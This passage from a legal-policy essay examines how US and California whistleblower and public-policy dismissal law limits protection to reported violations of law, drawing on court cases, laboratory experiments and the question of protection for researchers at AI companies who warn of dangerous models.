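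Justice Baxter thought this was unfair to employers, who would now have to study the rules that govern their customers. He agreed that air safety was vital, but argued that Congress's general wish to promote it was too broad to support a lawsuit and that the only specific rule did not apply to Ralee. He thought the majority was making policy, which judges were not supposed to do under *Gantt*.

### What other states accept

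States disagree about which texts can establish a public policy. The table draws on the surveys in *Pierce* and *Gantt*, with New York added, and gives each rule as the court stated it at the time. Some states have since changed their rules.

| Where the policy may come from | State and year of decision |
|---|---|
| Statutes, regulations, court decisions and some professional codes | New Jersey (1980), Missouri (1985) |
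| Constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions | Hawaii (1982) |
| Constitution and statutes, or court decisions where these are silent | Illinois (1981) |
| Constitution, statutes and regulations based on statutes | California (1998) |
| Constitution and statutes only | Wisconsin (1983), Kentucky (1983) |
| No public-policy claim | Alabama (1977), Florida (1978), New York (1983) |

Hawaii's rule is unusually generous to employees, because its courts ask whether the employer violated the "letter or purpose" of a provision. Alabama is at the other extreme. A woman there who said her hospital had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records had no claim.

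New York's highest court took the same position in *Murphy v. American Home Products*. Joseph Murphy, an assistant treasurer, said the company had fired him for telling top management about at least $50 million in illegal manipulation of pension reserves, which inflated the company's reported growth and its executives' bonuses. The court declined to create a public-policy claim because it thought the legislature was better placed to decide whether at-will employees needed protection and how far that protection should go. The legislature passed a whistleblower statute the following year, but under *Murphy* alone, even someone who reports a clear violation of law has no claim.

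In practice, the breadth of a state's list may matter less than how specific the text is. Pierce had the longest list to draw on and still lost, because the court found the Hippocratic oath too general. In 1979, a Colorado court held that the general principles in the statute on nurses' licenses did not give a claim to a nurse who had refused to cut her staff's overtime because she thought it would endanger patients. The year before, a West Virginia bank employee had succeeded after urging his employer to comply with the consumer credit laws, which set out what lenders had to do.

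### A high school coach and a protein shake

The California Court of Appeal's *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007) shows what happens to a dismissal claim when no statute supports it. James Carter taught and coached basketball at a high school. The football coach told a student that he was too small for top-level college football and suggested gaining weight with protein drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement. About a week after buying one, the student developed kidney problems and went to the hospital. Carter told the athletic director about the coach's advice, but the director said he would do nothing unless the parents got involved.

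Carter accepted a job at a school in another district, then learned that its interim principal would be the football coach's wife. The district let him go at the end of his second probationary year. A jury found that his report about the coach was a motivating reason and awarded him $1,185,258.

The appeals court overturned the entire award. It accepted that there might be good reasons to stop coaches from recommending such products to students, and that the district's decision might have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty." But no law prohibited such recommendations, and the court said only the legislature could change that.

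Carter's best argument rested on a section of the Education Code about medication in schools. Its regulations defined medication to include nutritional supplements. But the section only allowed school staff to help students take doctor-prescribed medication during the school day. It did not prohibit anything, and it had little to do with a coach's advice about a drink from a shop. The court said a statute must describe the forbidden conduct well enough for an employer to recognize the policy.

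Section 1102.5 did not support Carter's claim either. The coach had broken no law, and Carter had gone to the athletic director because a student had been hurt, not because he thought a law had been broken. The court held that such a belief would have been unreasonable anyway.

*Carter* contrasts uncomfortably with an earlier case, *Hentzel v. Singer Co.*, in which an employee had complained about coworkers smoking. CalChamber's *Avoiding Public Policy Violations* explains that the claim succeeded because the court regarded safety at work as a fundamental public purpose. California has workplace safety statutes, so a complaint about smoke in an office could support a claim even though a report about a hospitalized student could not. *Carter* is still useful to employers, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, lists it among the limits on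 public-policy claims.

### What an AI safety researcher would have to cite

Suppose a researcher at a California AI company warns her managers that a new model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the company fires her. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who has written about AI whistleblowers, thinks an employee in roughly her position might win a public-policy claim. LawAI is more cautious, noting that even a lawyer often cannot predict the outcome. In California, her claim depends largely on whether she can identify a law that supports it.

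To bring the claim, she must have been an employee. Independent contractors cannot bring it, according to Advocate's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy*, so an outside tester whose contract the company cancels cannot use it. She must also prove that she was discharged, but a resignation the company forced on her can count, as it did for Vincent Gantt.

She then needs a constitutional provision, statute or regulation that protects the public, was in force when the company fired her and describes the kind of conduct she reported. It can be federal, like the aviation rules in *Green*. She also needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the company violated that provision or at least, as in *Green*, undermined the policy behind a specific rule. A general statement that AI should be safe would probably not be enough. A professional code of ethics for engineers might help her in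 New Jersey, but not in California unless a statute or regulation gave it legal force.

The Supreme Court of California held in 1994, in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch*, that employees cannot use a public policy claim to enforce an employer's internal policies. In *Green*, the court distinguished internal procedures that are part of a legal scheme, such as inspections that help an aircraft manufacturer meet FAA requirements. This matters for AI companies because SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a researcher who reports that such a company ignored its framework can cite a statute.

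SB 53 also protects some reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as Ben Gantt explains. An engineer with other duties could argue that the act nevertheless declares a fundamental policy that covers her dismissal. The company would cite *Jennings v. Marralle*, a 1994 case about an age discrimination statute that exempted employers with fewer than five workers. The court refused to let an employee of an exempt business sue based on the statute's policy, because the legislature had chosen to leave those employers out. The engineer would cite *Green*, where the court applied the policy behind a regulation to a supplier that the regulation did not bind. Her case looks closer to *Jennings*, since the legislature deliberately limited which employees SB 53 protects, but she would have a serious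 argument.

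## Reasons for limiting protection to illegality, and the replies

Most of the recorded reasons for requiring a reported violation of law come from judges, who have to explain why they reject a worker's claim. Legislators can leave lawful dangers out of a statute without explaining why. Anyone defending a statute like section 1102.5 therefore has to rely on court decisions about public-policy claims or on later scholarship, and an argument about what judges should do doesn't always apply to legislators.

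### Who decides which dangers are acceptable

In *Murphy*, New York's highest court left the protection of at-will employees to the legislature, and in *Gantt* the California court feared that judges would mistake their own preferences for public policy. Both courts were worried about judges making law. Their concern gives a legislature no reason to leave reports of danger unprotected, because these courts said such decisions belonged to the legislature.

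This argument has weaknesses even when applied only to judges. The Supreme Court of California quoted a 1986 Vermont decision that rejected the idea that only legislatures can define the public policy behind these claims. In New York, judges had themselves created the at-will rule that *Murphy* left in place. *Case Sequence* (2019), a Cardozo School of Law course reader, reprints the 1895 decision that adopted the rule from a treatise by a writer named Wood. It also reprints *Weiner v. McGraw-Hill*, decided a year before *Murphy*, in which the same court noted that later commentators thought Wood had very little authority for the rule. Employers could fairly answer that they had relied on the rule for almost ninety years.

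A broader version of the democratic argument does apply to legislators. It holds that they weigh dangers against costs on everyone's behalf, so a single employee or jury should not reopen the question of whether to permit something they have allowed. For example, a state legislature might consider requiring fences around backyard swimming pools, hear from parents, doctors and builders, and vote against it because of the cost. A salesman at a pool company then writes to the health department that unfenced pools are dangerous, and the company fires him. If he could sue, a jury would have to consider whether unfenced pools are a serious danger, which the legislature had just debated. His letter also told the state nothing new. The democratic argument seems right in his case, since he can still campaign for a different vote.

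But suppose the company also sells a pool cover that looks solid but gives way under a toddler, no law mentions pool covers, and only the engineer who tested it knows of the danger. The legislature hasn't accepted this danger, because it doesn't know about it, and it may never find out if the company can fire the engineer for telling the state.

Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a similar gap in knowledge between the companies that design AI and the public. One example is a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. A lawyer in the case pointed out that users don't know what they are not seeing. Katyal also describes how Christopher Wylie, who had worked at the political data firm Cambridge Analytica, set off several federal inquiries by revealing that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles.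 LawAI therefore treats whistleblower laws as a cheap way for the government to gather information.

It is harder to tell what a government has decided when a bill fails. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, but he then appointed a working group to study frontier AI, so the veto was presumably not a final decision to accept the risks the bill addressed. The group's draft report included a section on the importance of protecting whistleblowers.

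If the law protected the engineer's report, the company could still sell the pool cover, and the health department could still read the report and do nothing. A jury would decide only whether the company fired her for the report and whether she had reasonable grounds to think the danger was serious. The jury would have to form some view about risk, so the argument that legislators should decide which risks to allow still has a little force. That argument is much stronger against people who want to reargue a decision that legislators made knowing the facts.

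### Employers' freedom, loyalty and secrets

Employers mainly argue that they need to be free to manage. The majority in *Geary* worried that employers would become afraid to use their judgment about whom to keep. Each time a law protects reports about a new subject, dismissed workers gain another possible claim, and a cautious employer may keep a bad worker to avoid a lawsuit.

The legality requirement limits this burden in a fairly principled way, because an employer has no legitimate interest in hiding its crimes, while managers have to decide which lawful risks to take. The court in *Gantt* gave a related reason, writing that allowing dismissals against fundamental public policy would "sanction lawlessness." That reason doesn't apply to a dismissal over a lawful danger, since upholding it doesn't help anyone break the law.

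Freedom of contract works best when the people who make a bargain also bear its consequences, but the people in danger are often neither the employer nor the worker. Until 2024, as LawAI recounts, OpenAI made departing employees choose between giving up their vested equity and signing contracts that would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts. After the terms became public, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop them. An employee who signed and kept the equity may have been happy with the deal, but members of the public who would have wanted to hear the criticism had no part in it.

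Another concern is loyalty, since managers have to tell their staff things in confidence and may trust staff less if the law makes reporting easier. Wallmeier and Promann (2025) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 147 students in Hamburg. A student playing a manager could embezzle money from a third party, and a student playing an employee could report it. The manager could then send the employee money, which the experimenters tripled, and the employee chose how much to send back. Managers embezzled 41 percent of the time when employees had no protection, but 8 percent when employees could report anonymously and were immune from financial punishment. The share of employees willing to make a false report rose from 13 to 54 percent.

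Immunity did reduce trust. When employees could already report anonymously, adding it cut the share of managers who sent them any money from 34 to 17 percent. But managers tended to be more willing to send money after an employee had let embezzlement go unreported, while false reports made no clear difference. Some of the lost trust therefore seems to have been confidence that employees would cover for their managers, and the law should not encourage that kind of loyalty.

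Employers have a stronger argument about secrets. LawAI accepts that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would be a mistake, because a company could obtain a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by hiring one employee who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. But both risks come from disclosing information to the wrong people, and they apply to reports of crimes too. LawAI proposes protecting only reports to a government office that can keep them secure. Legislators would also need to extend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, which currently covers only suspected violations of law.

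### Fair notice

The court in *Gantt* also thought employers should be able to find out in advance which dismissals are illegal. It quoted a 1983 opinion by Kentucky's highest court, which said employers have a legitimate interest in having the claim "clearly defined and suitably controlled." This is a serious concern when a jury can award $1.34 million, as Gantt's did. Wisconsin's highest court, in *Brockmeyer v. Dun & Bradstreet*, limited workers to contract damages. Limiting damages is another way to protect employers who make honest mistakes, and it doesn't require denying protection to workers who report lawful dangers.

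Fair notice is a good reason for judges to be careful about creating new claims, but a weaker reason for legislators to write narrow statutes, because a statute itself gives notice. An employer that reads a law against firing people for reporting serious dangers knows what it must not do, without having to predict every danger its workers might report.

The legality requirement also gives employers less warning than one might expect. Under *Ross*, workers don't have to name the law they have in mind. Contreras's employer lost even though a lawyer who read the Equal Pay Act carefully would have told the company his pay was legal.

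"Serious danger" is still a vague phrase. An explosives maker could reasonably ask where the normal risks of its business end and reportable dangers begin, and a short statute may not specify this. Employers would probably have to wait for courts to decide case by case.

### A test that courts can use

The Wisconsin court wanted an official text because it thought public policy was too vague. The Kentucky court added that judges, rather than juries, should decide whether the law protects the right a worker claims. Together, these rules let a judge end a hopeless case early by looking up a statute. In the coach's protein-drink case, the appeals court could settle the main question by reading the Education Code. Under a danger-based law, the question would have been what creatine does to a teenager's kidneys, and both sides would have needed experts.

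Even if judges find an illegality test convenient, workers may find it hard to apply, because they have to decide whether to speak before any judge is involved. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose that a government office for AI whistleblowers include an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe a company has violated the law. They point out that violations of AI rules may not be obvious. A safety tester is probably better at judging whether a model is dangerous than whether releasing it violates a regulation.

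Judges can also handle questions about danger. Section 1553 of the stimulus law already requires them to decide whether a worker reasonably believed there was a "substantial and specific" danger. Such questions will sometimes make a case longer and more expensive, but courts routinely hear expert evidence about dangerous products.

### Workers who report to save their jobs

Scholars have also worried that workers will misuse whistleblower laws. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2018), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider cite a 1996 study of New York City's administration by Anechiarico and Jacobs, who wrote that some incompetent or disgruntled employees file whistleblower claims to keep their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* also reports that OSHA, the federal agency that handles many retaliation complaints, dismissed 56 percent of the 27,921 cases it decided between 2006 and 2016. That figure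 is hard to interpret because a complaint can fail even if the worker was honest.

Mechtenberg and colleagues tested the concern in an experiment with 600 people, almost all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Each group of four had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party who made no decisions. The employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving, but the third party would then lose 70 points, or 50 if the prosecutor discovered the misbehavior. The employee then decided whether to report the employer, and the prosecutor decided whether to investigate. An employer caught misbehaving was fined 60 points. Prosecutors did better by investigating real misbehavior but lost points by investigating an innocent employer.

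At the end of each round, the employer could dismiss the employee unless the rules forbade it. On average, half of the employees had low productivity, and their employers would earn more by replacing them. These employees had a reason to want protection whether or not the employer had misbehaved.

The researchers varied what an employee had to do to get protection. In one version, nobody could get it. In another, any report was enough. In a third, an employee was protected only if an investigation confirmed the misbehavior. Each group of participants played 30 rounds under a single set of rules.

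| Share of participants | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-productivity employees who reported real misbehavior | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| High-productivity employees who reported real misbehavior | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Low-productivity employees who made a false report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| High-productivity employees who made a false report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
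| Prosecutors who investigated after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers of low-productivity employees who misbehaved | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers of high-productivity employees who misbehaved | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Workers had good reason to fear retaliation. Without protection, employers dismissed about 30 percent of the productive employees who reported them, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't, even though dismissing a productive employee cost the employer money. Protection made employees, productive or not, more willing to report real misbehavior.

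Protecting anyone who made a report also led to many more false reports. Only 58 percent of reports were about real misbehavior, down from 71 percent without protection. Prosecutors investigated fewer of the reports, and employers did not behave any better. The increase in misbehavior shown in the table, from 42 to 56 percent, was not statistically significant.

Requiring confirmation removed most of the false reports, and true reports did not fall significantly. But Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend the requirement as a policy. Real whistleblowers might wait years for a court to confirm what they said, and would lose their protection if investigators made a mistake. In another version of the game, where investigations missed 30 percent of the misbehavior, employers misbehaved more often than when investigations were perfect.

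These results don't test the legality requirement, because the instructions in every version said that a fictitious law forbade the misbehavior, so every report was about breaking the law. The version in which any report brings protection is based on existing law in the United States and Britain. The false reports are therefore a possible drawback of laws that already protect reports of illegality. Requiring a reported violation wouldn't necessarily prevent them, since a worker who is willing to lie can invent a crime as well as a danger.

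A law that protected reports of danger might still attract more weak reports. A claim that money is missing is easier to disprove than a claim that a product might hurt someone one day. The experiment doesn't show how much this matters, because its false reports came from employees who knew that nothing was wrong. A danger-based law would also have to deal with people who sincerely overestimate a danger.

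The two Hamburg experiments also differ in whether reports had to be investigated. In Wallmeier and Promann's experiment, the authority investigated every report automatically, so false reports could not make it less attentive, and protection greatly reduced embezzlement. That benefit did not appear in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, where prosecutors could ignore reports. The harm from false reports may therefore depend largely on whether investigators have the time and money to check them.

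A program limited to violations of law can still be hard to run. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. They also cite criticism that only 30 to 50 employees were sorting through the tips.

More staff would not solve everything. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) uses a game-theory model of Britain's National Health Service to argue that protecting people's jobs can increase the number of reports without increasing the share that management accepts as valid. Colleagues who could back up a report may stay quiet because their testimony would draw attention to their own conduct. They may worry about this even when nobody has broken the law, because a bad but legal decision can still damage a doctor's career.

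### What thirty known cases can tell us

The case for keeping protection narrow would be stronger if most whistleblowers acted mainly out of self-interest. Beri and Baker studied the motives of 30 real whistleblowers, whom they chose at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 pieces of information about each case, and gave a range for anything they could not find out.

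At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. Motives overlapped, and at least ten people also had a grudge, while eight had a financial motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly. They most often reported fraud (23 percent) and safety violations (20 percent).

People have an incentive to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to try to correct for this. They also cite an earlier study of drug industry whistleblowers, who most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives even though their lawsuits could earn them a share of the money recovered.

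A bigger problem, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, mostly in famous cases. Someone who invented a complaint to avoid being fired is unlikely to end up on a list of notable whistleblowers. The study is good evidence that people with moral motives suffer retaliation, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all reports are weak or dishonest.

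Protecting only reports made through confidential channels, such as a government office, might satisfy employers who worry about secrets, but workers are likely to go elsewhere if the office ignores them. Half of the whistleblowers studied first reported inside their organization, but at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. At least 40 percent had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

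Neither this study nor the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues compares workers protected only for reporting illegality with workers also protected for reporting danger. They also can't show how many people knew about a lawful danger and said nothing because the law would not protect them. Researchers would need to compare similar workers under both kinds of law, and check what became of their reports, to find out whether laws that cover danger bring in useful warnings or mostly weak ones.

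### Scandals and compromises

Legislators may also have chosen narrow wording for reasons largely unrelated to these arguments. Whistleblower statutes often follow a scandal and cover the kind of wrong that caused it. *Whistle While You Work* (2025), a business history paper, gives an early example in the False Claims Act of 1863, which rewarded people who exposed fraud by military contractors. The paper dates the main growth of protection for corporate employees to the years after Watergate. Sarbanes-Oxley fits the pattern because it followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom and covers a list of frauds and securities violations.

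This explains why a statute covers one subject and not another, but it doesn't fully explain why the statute requires a violation of law. The 1980 asbestos law dealt with a hazard and did not require a broken rule. Corporate scandals probably produce laws about illegality because so many involve crimes.

AI whistleblower laws may turn out differently. According to LawAI, news about OpenAI's exit contracts first drew legislators' serious attention to AI whistleblowers. People were angry mainly because the company had tried to silence former employees who wanted to warn about risks that were often legal. That may have made it easier for legislators to consider protecting reports of danger.

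Narrow laws are also easier to pass. Few companies want to argue in public that they should be free to fire someone for reporting a crime, but they can object to a law about "danger" by saying that nobody knows what it covers. Legislators may keep laws narrow for this reason, but that is an inference, since they seldom announce that they left something out to avoid a fight. For example, while SB 53 was pending, LawAI thought the bill was clearly drafted to minimize controversy rather than to give the strongest possible protection. Some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53.

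Legislators who need a compromise can narrow a bill without limiting protection to violations of law. SB 53's drafters did this by covering only certain catastrophic dangers at frontier AI companies.

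## What counts as a law, rule or regulation

The wording of a whistleblower statute determines whether it protects an employee who reports that the company ignored a permit, a contract, an industry standard or its own safety policy. The main whistleblower provision for federal employees, section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation," as well as gross mismanagement and danger. The table applies California's section 1102.5, which lists only statutes, rules and regulations.

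| What the employer broke | Can a worker report it under section 1102.5? |
|---|---|
| Constitution | Not listed, but an appeals court allowed a claim based on due process |
| State or federal statute | Yes |
| State or federal agency regulation | Yes |
| City or county ordinance | Yes, since 2014 |
| Condition of a permit or license | Usually, because a statute or regulation requires the holder to comply |
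| Court order | Usually, because willful disobedience is a crime |
| Agency manual or guideline | Doubtful |
| Contract | Not for that reason alone |
| Professional code | Only if a law or regulation gives it legal force |
| Industry standard | Only if a law or regulation requires it |
| Company policy | Only if a law or regulation requires the company to follow it |

In *Ross*, a prosecutor who objected to a murder case based a whistleblower claim on due process. Constitutional rights seldom help employees of private companies, because most of these rights limit only governments. California's constitutional right to privacy is an exception, since it also binds businesses.

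### An air marshal and the meaning of "law"

In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its air marshals about a plot to hijack passenger planes. A few days later Robert MacLean, a marshal based in Las Vegas, received a text message canceling all overnight missions from the city until early August. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought canceling the missions was dangerous, and illegal because a federal statute required marshals on high-risk flights. An inspector general's office told him that nothing could be done, so he went to a reporter. The TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours of the story. It later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him.

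His case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Under one exception, an employee loses protection if the disclosure itself was "specifically prohibited by law." TSA regulations prohibited disclosing details about air marshals' missions, so the Court had to decide whether a regulation counted as "law" in that exception. It did not decide which violations an employee may report.

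Seven justices held that it did not. In the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had used the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in section 2302, once in the same sentence as the exception, so its choice of "law" alone looked deliberate. He also noted that if regulations counted, an agency could escape the whistleblower statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing.

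The government also relied on the statute under which the TSA had to write those regulations. The Court replied that this statute "does not prohibit anything." It required the agency to ban disclosures only if an official decided that they would harm transportation security, so the ban came from the agency. Justices Sotomayor and Kennedy dissented on this point because they thought Congress had already banned harmful disclosures and had left the agency only to identify them. But they agreed that a regulation was not "law" under the exception.

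Reading "law" narrowly helped whistleblowers when the word appeared in an exception, but the same reading hurts them when it appears in a provision that grants protection. Timothy Rainey, a program director at the State Department, refused an order that he thought would violate the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing. According to Justia's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), he believed the order would make him interfere improperly in a contractor's personnel decisions. The law protected federal employees who refused to "violate a law." In *Rainey v. Department of State* (2015), the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears such cases, followed *MacLean* and held that this meant only a statute. The board ruled against Rainey, and a federal appeals court agreed.

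*Senate Report 115-30* describes how the appeals court had relied on *MacLean*. Congress then passed the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which extended the provision to orders to violate a rule or regulation. Rainey had also cited a State Department training course, which would still be a weak basis for a refusal.

### How one missing word excluded city law

California's section 1102.5 had a similar problem until 2014. It covered violations of state and federal law but did not mention the local laws of cities and counties.

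This omission mattered in the California Court of Appeal case *Edgerly v. City of Oakland* (2012). Deborah Edgerly, Oakland's city administrator, said she had refused to reimburse the mayor, Ron Dellums, for higher utility bills after a security upgrade at his home. She said she had also opposed his attempt to sign a $150,000 contract without the city council's approval, and had refused to dismiss senior officials so that he could give their jobs to campaign supporters. The mayor fired her in July 2008, a few weeks before she planned to retire. Shortly before the firing, there had been a public controversy over her intervention in a police incident involving her nephew.

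Edgerly relied mainly on the city charter, ordinances, civil service rules and personnel manual. She argued that a city's laws have the force of state law, so breaking them violated state law too. The court disagreed. The legislature had written "federal, state, or local law" into other whistleblower statutes and referred to local laws in more than 200 other sections of California's codes, so the court assumed the legislature had left "local" out of section 1102.5 on purpose. The court also saw no reason to supervise how Oakland enforced its own charter, since the state constitution lets charter cities run their own affairs.

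She also cited a state statute that forbids officials from influencing government decisions in which they have a financial interest. But the regulations under that statute excluded expense reimbursements, so the requests she had questioned did not violate it.

Ten months after the decision, the legislature added the missing word, "local," to the Labor Code. The Assembly passed the bill 76 to 0 and the Senate approved the final version 39 to 0, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2013). The California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2013) called the changes "prudent" and did not mention Edgerly, but the law firm Weintraub's *More Whistles May Be Blowing* connects the amendment with her case. The new word applied to workers who refused to break local rules as well as to those who reported violations, according to a digest of the bill (California Legislature, 2013).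 The bill also overrode another of the court's reasons for rejecting Edgerly's claim, that questioning expenses was part of her job.

The amendment added the word "local" in a slightly awkward place. The section covers a violation of a "state or federal statute" or of a "local, state, or federal rule or regulation." A city ordinance is more like a statute than a regulation, so an employer could argue that the section still excludes ordinances, though that reading would defeat much of the amendment's purpose. In *Kirkpatrick v. City of Oakland*, a federal trial court accepted that a report could be protected if it gave reason to suspect a violation of Oakland's municipal code. The code forbids public servants to use their positions for private gain, and the plaintiff had reported two incidents involving a city commissioner.

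Workers still have to tell the court which law they believed was broken. The Alameda County Superior Court told the plaintiff in *Armstrong vs The City of Oakland* to explain what he disclosed, to whom, and what law he reasonably believed had been broken. In a tentative 2025 ruling, it found that his revised complaint still did not describe whistleblowing under the statute.

### Manuals, guidelines and mandatory rules

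Public agencies also issue manuals, policy letters and guidelines, which can look like rules to the people who have to follow them. In *Mueller v. County of Los Angeles* (2009), a firefighter objected to the transfer of two colleagues. His claim failed partly because it concerned the fire department's own policies, which were local, according to the California Court of Appeal's account in Edgerly's case. Since the amendment, being local no longer disqualifies a policy, but a worker still has to show that it is a "rule or regulation." In *Nejadian*, decided after the amendment, the county's rebuilding guidelines did not qualify.

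Federal employees have had more success with internal rules. *Number 136*, an official summary of decisions, reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board reconsidered a 1998 precedent on personnel rules. That precedent had excluded violations of those rules because they were not the kind of fraud, waste or abuse Congress had in mind. The statute covers "any" violation of a law, rule or regulation, and the board now accepts that breaking a personnel rule can qualify.

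In *Baillie v. Department of Energy* (2022), a nonprecedential decision of the Merit Systems Protection Board, Whitney Baillie had received a job offer and complained that the agency's policy letter and salary guidebook entitled her to a higher pay band. The agency withdrew the offer. The board thought a reasonable person could take these documents for rules, and at that early stage she did not have to prove that they were. But she lost because neither document required a higher salary. The guidebook listed factors to consider and left the decision to the agency.

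A federal appeals court drew the same distinction in the case of Rory Flynn, a lawyer who ran the SEC section that helps the commission decide appeals. According to *Flynn v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (Wynn, 2017), Flynn believed that about half of the section's cases were taking longer than the SEC's Rule 900(a) allowed. He raised this with many people, including the SEC's chairwoman. He was due to discuss it with her successor in May 2013, but the successor's office canceled the meeting, and his supervisor fired him days later, citing poor performance.

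Rule 900(a) was probably a "rule," because the Administrative Procedure Act defines that word broadly enough to include statements of an agency's procedures. The court did not have to decide this, since both sides agreed that whistleblower law covered the provision. The problem for Flynn was that the deadlines were only guidelines. Decisions "should" come within seven months "to the extent possible," but the commission could take longer. The court held that no one could reasonably think that missing such a deadline was a violation.

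Rule 900(b), by contrast, stated that the SEC's general counsel "shall" report on late cases and give specified information about them. Flynn thought the reports left out some of that information. The court sent this part of the case back because the judge below had not analyzed it separately, according to FEDmanager's *In First Federal Whistleblower Retaliation Case, Fourth Circuit Explores Definition of "Rule"*.

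This distinction matters for AI safety because much of the official guidance on it is voluntary. For example, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends practices to companies but does not require them. An employee who reports that a developer ignored the framework is in much the same position as Flynn with his seven-month target.

### Permits, court orders, contracts and company policies

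Some documents are not laws, but violating them breaks a law that requires people to obey them. Suppose a chicken-processing plant's permit limits how much grease it may discharge into a river with its wastewater. The permit is neither a statute nor a regulation, but the federal Clean Water Act forbids discharges that do not comply with a permit. A worker who reports that the wastewater contains too much grease is therefore reporting a violation of a federal statute. Similarly, California's Penal Code makes it a crime to willfully disobey a court order.

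Breaching a contract usually does not violate a law, rule or regulation. If a bakery promises a hotel fresh rolls by six every morning but keeps delivering them at eight, it may owe the hotel money, but it has not broken a statute. Section 1102.5 therefore does not protect a driver who complains about the late deliveries. It might protect a driver who reported that the bakery charged the hotel for rolls it knew it had never delivered, because that could be fraud.

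*Pierce* allowed some professional codes to support a dismissal claim in New Jersey, but California's section 1102.5 requires a statute, rule or regulation. California has put a code of conduct for licensed professional engineers into its regulations, so a licensed bridge engineer can cite it. Most people who build AI models do not hold such a license, and the ethics codes of computing associations are private documents.

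A company can change its own policy more easily than it can change any of the other norms. The draft of the California report on frontier AI seemed to suggest protecting people who report risky conduct that violates company policies, even if it is legal. Bullock and Arnold (2025) commented on that draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* and advised against making a policy violation a condition of protection. A company with a strict safety policy would give its employees more to report than a company with a vague one, so the condition would discourage companies from writing strict policies. They recommended asking instead how serious and likely the danger is. The problem they identified does not arise in the same way if a statute requires every company to have a safety policy and follow it, as SB 53 does for the largest frontier developers.

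### How a private standard becomes law

Private organizations write many of the technical standards that industries follow. Breaking one is normally not a violation of law unless a legislature or agency has made the standard compulsory. In 2008, for example, Congress made ASTM F963, a voluntary American safety standard for toys, mandatory. Before the change took effect, a factory worker who reported that a toy failed the standard might not have been reporting a violation of law. Afterward, the same report concerned a breach of federal law, even if the wording of the standard and the danger to children had not changed.

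Agencies often make a published standard binding through "incorporation by reference," in which a regulation names the standard and requires compliance with it instead of reprinting the text. A worker who relies on such a standard needs to check its edition and its wording. Federal agencies incorporate a particular edition, so a company that ignores a newer one may be breaking no law until the agency updates its regulation. Incorporation also does not necessarily make every sentence of the standard compulsory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's general industry regulations, for example, adopt only the mandatory provisions of the standards they incorporate, such as those that use the word "shall."

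Private standards can matter under Sarbanes-Oxley too. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the main accounting standards for American companies. Under an SEC regulation, financial statements filed with the commission are presumed misleading if they do not follow generally accepted accounting principles. An accountant at a public company who reports a serious departure from those principles can therefore connect the report to an SEC rule.

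If a regulation required frontier developers to follow a private standard for testing models, section 1102.5 would protect their employees when they reported violations of that standard, without any change to the whistleblower law.

### Whether negligence is a violation of law

The legality requirement would hardly matter if carelessness counted as a violation, because many dangers result from carelessness. Section 1714 of the California Civil Code might seem to have this effect, since it makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill." An engineer fired for warning about a dangerous AI model could argue that releasing it would be negligent, that negligence violates section 1714, and that she had therefore reported a violation of a state statute.

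This argument probably fails. Section 1714 deals with who must pay for an injury. It does not forbid careless risks, and a company that takes one without hurting anybody owes nothing under it. The statute in *MacLean* likewise prohibited nothing by itself. Section 1714 also leaves judges to work out what ordinary care requires. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court held that the section did not stop judges from developing the law of negligence. Section 1102.5 does not list judge-made law.

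*Carter* and *Patten* also count against the argument. The coach who recommended the protein drink may well have been careless, and the school with too few staff to keep it safe may have been too, but both workers who complained lost on this point. Neither result depended on section 1714, so the argument remains possible. But the California Court of Appeal later recalled that the *Patten* court worried about creating "a legion of undeserving protected whistleblowers," and a rule that covered every report of carelessness would make that worry much more serious.

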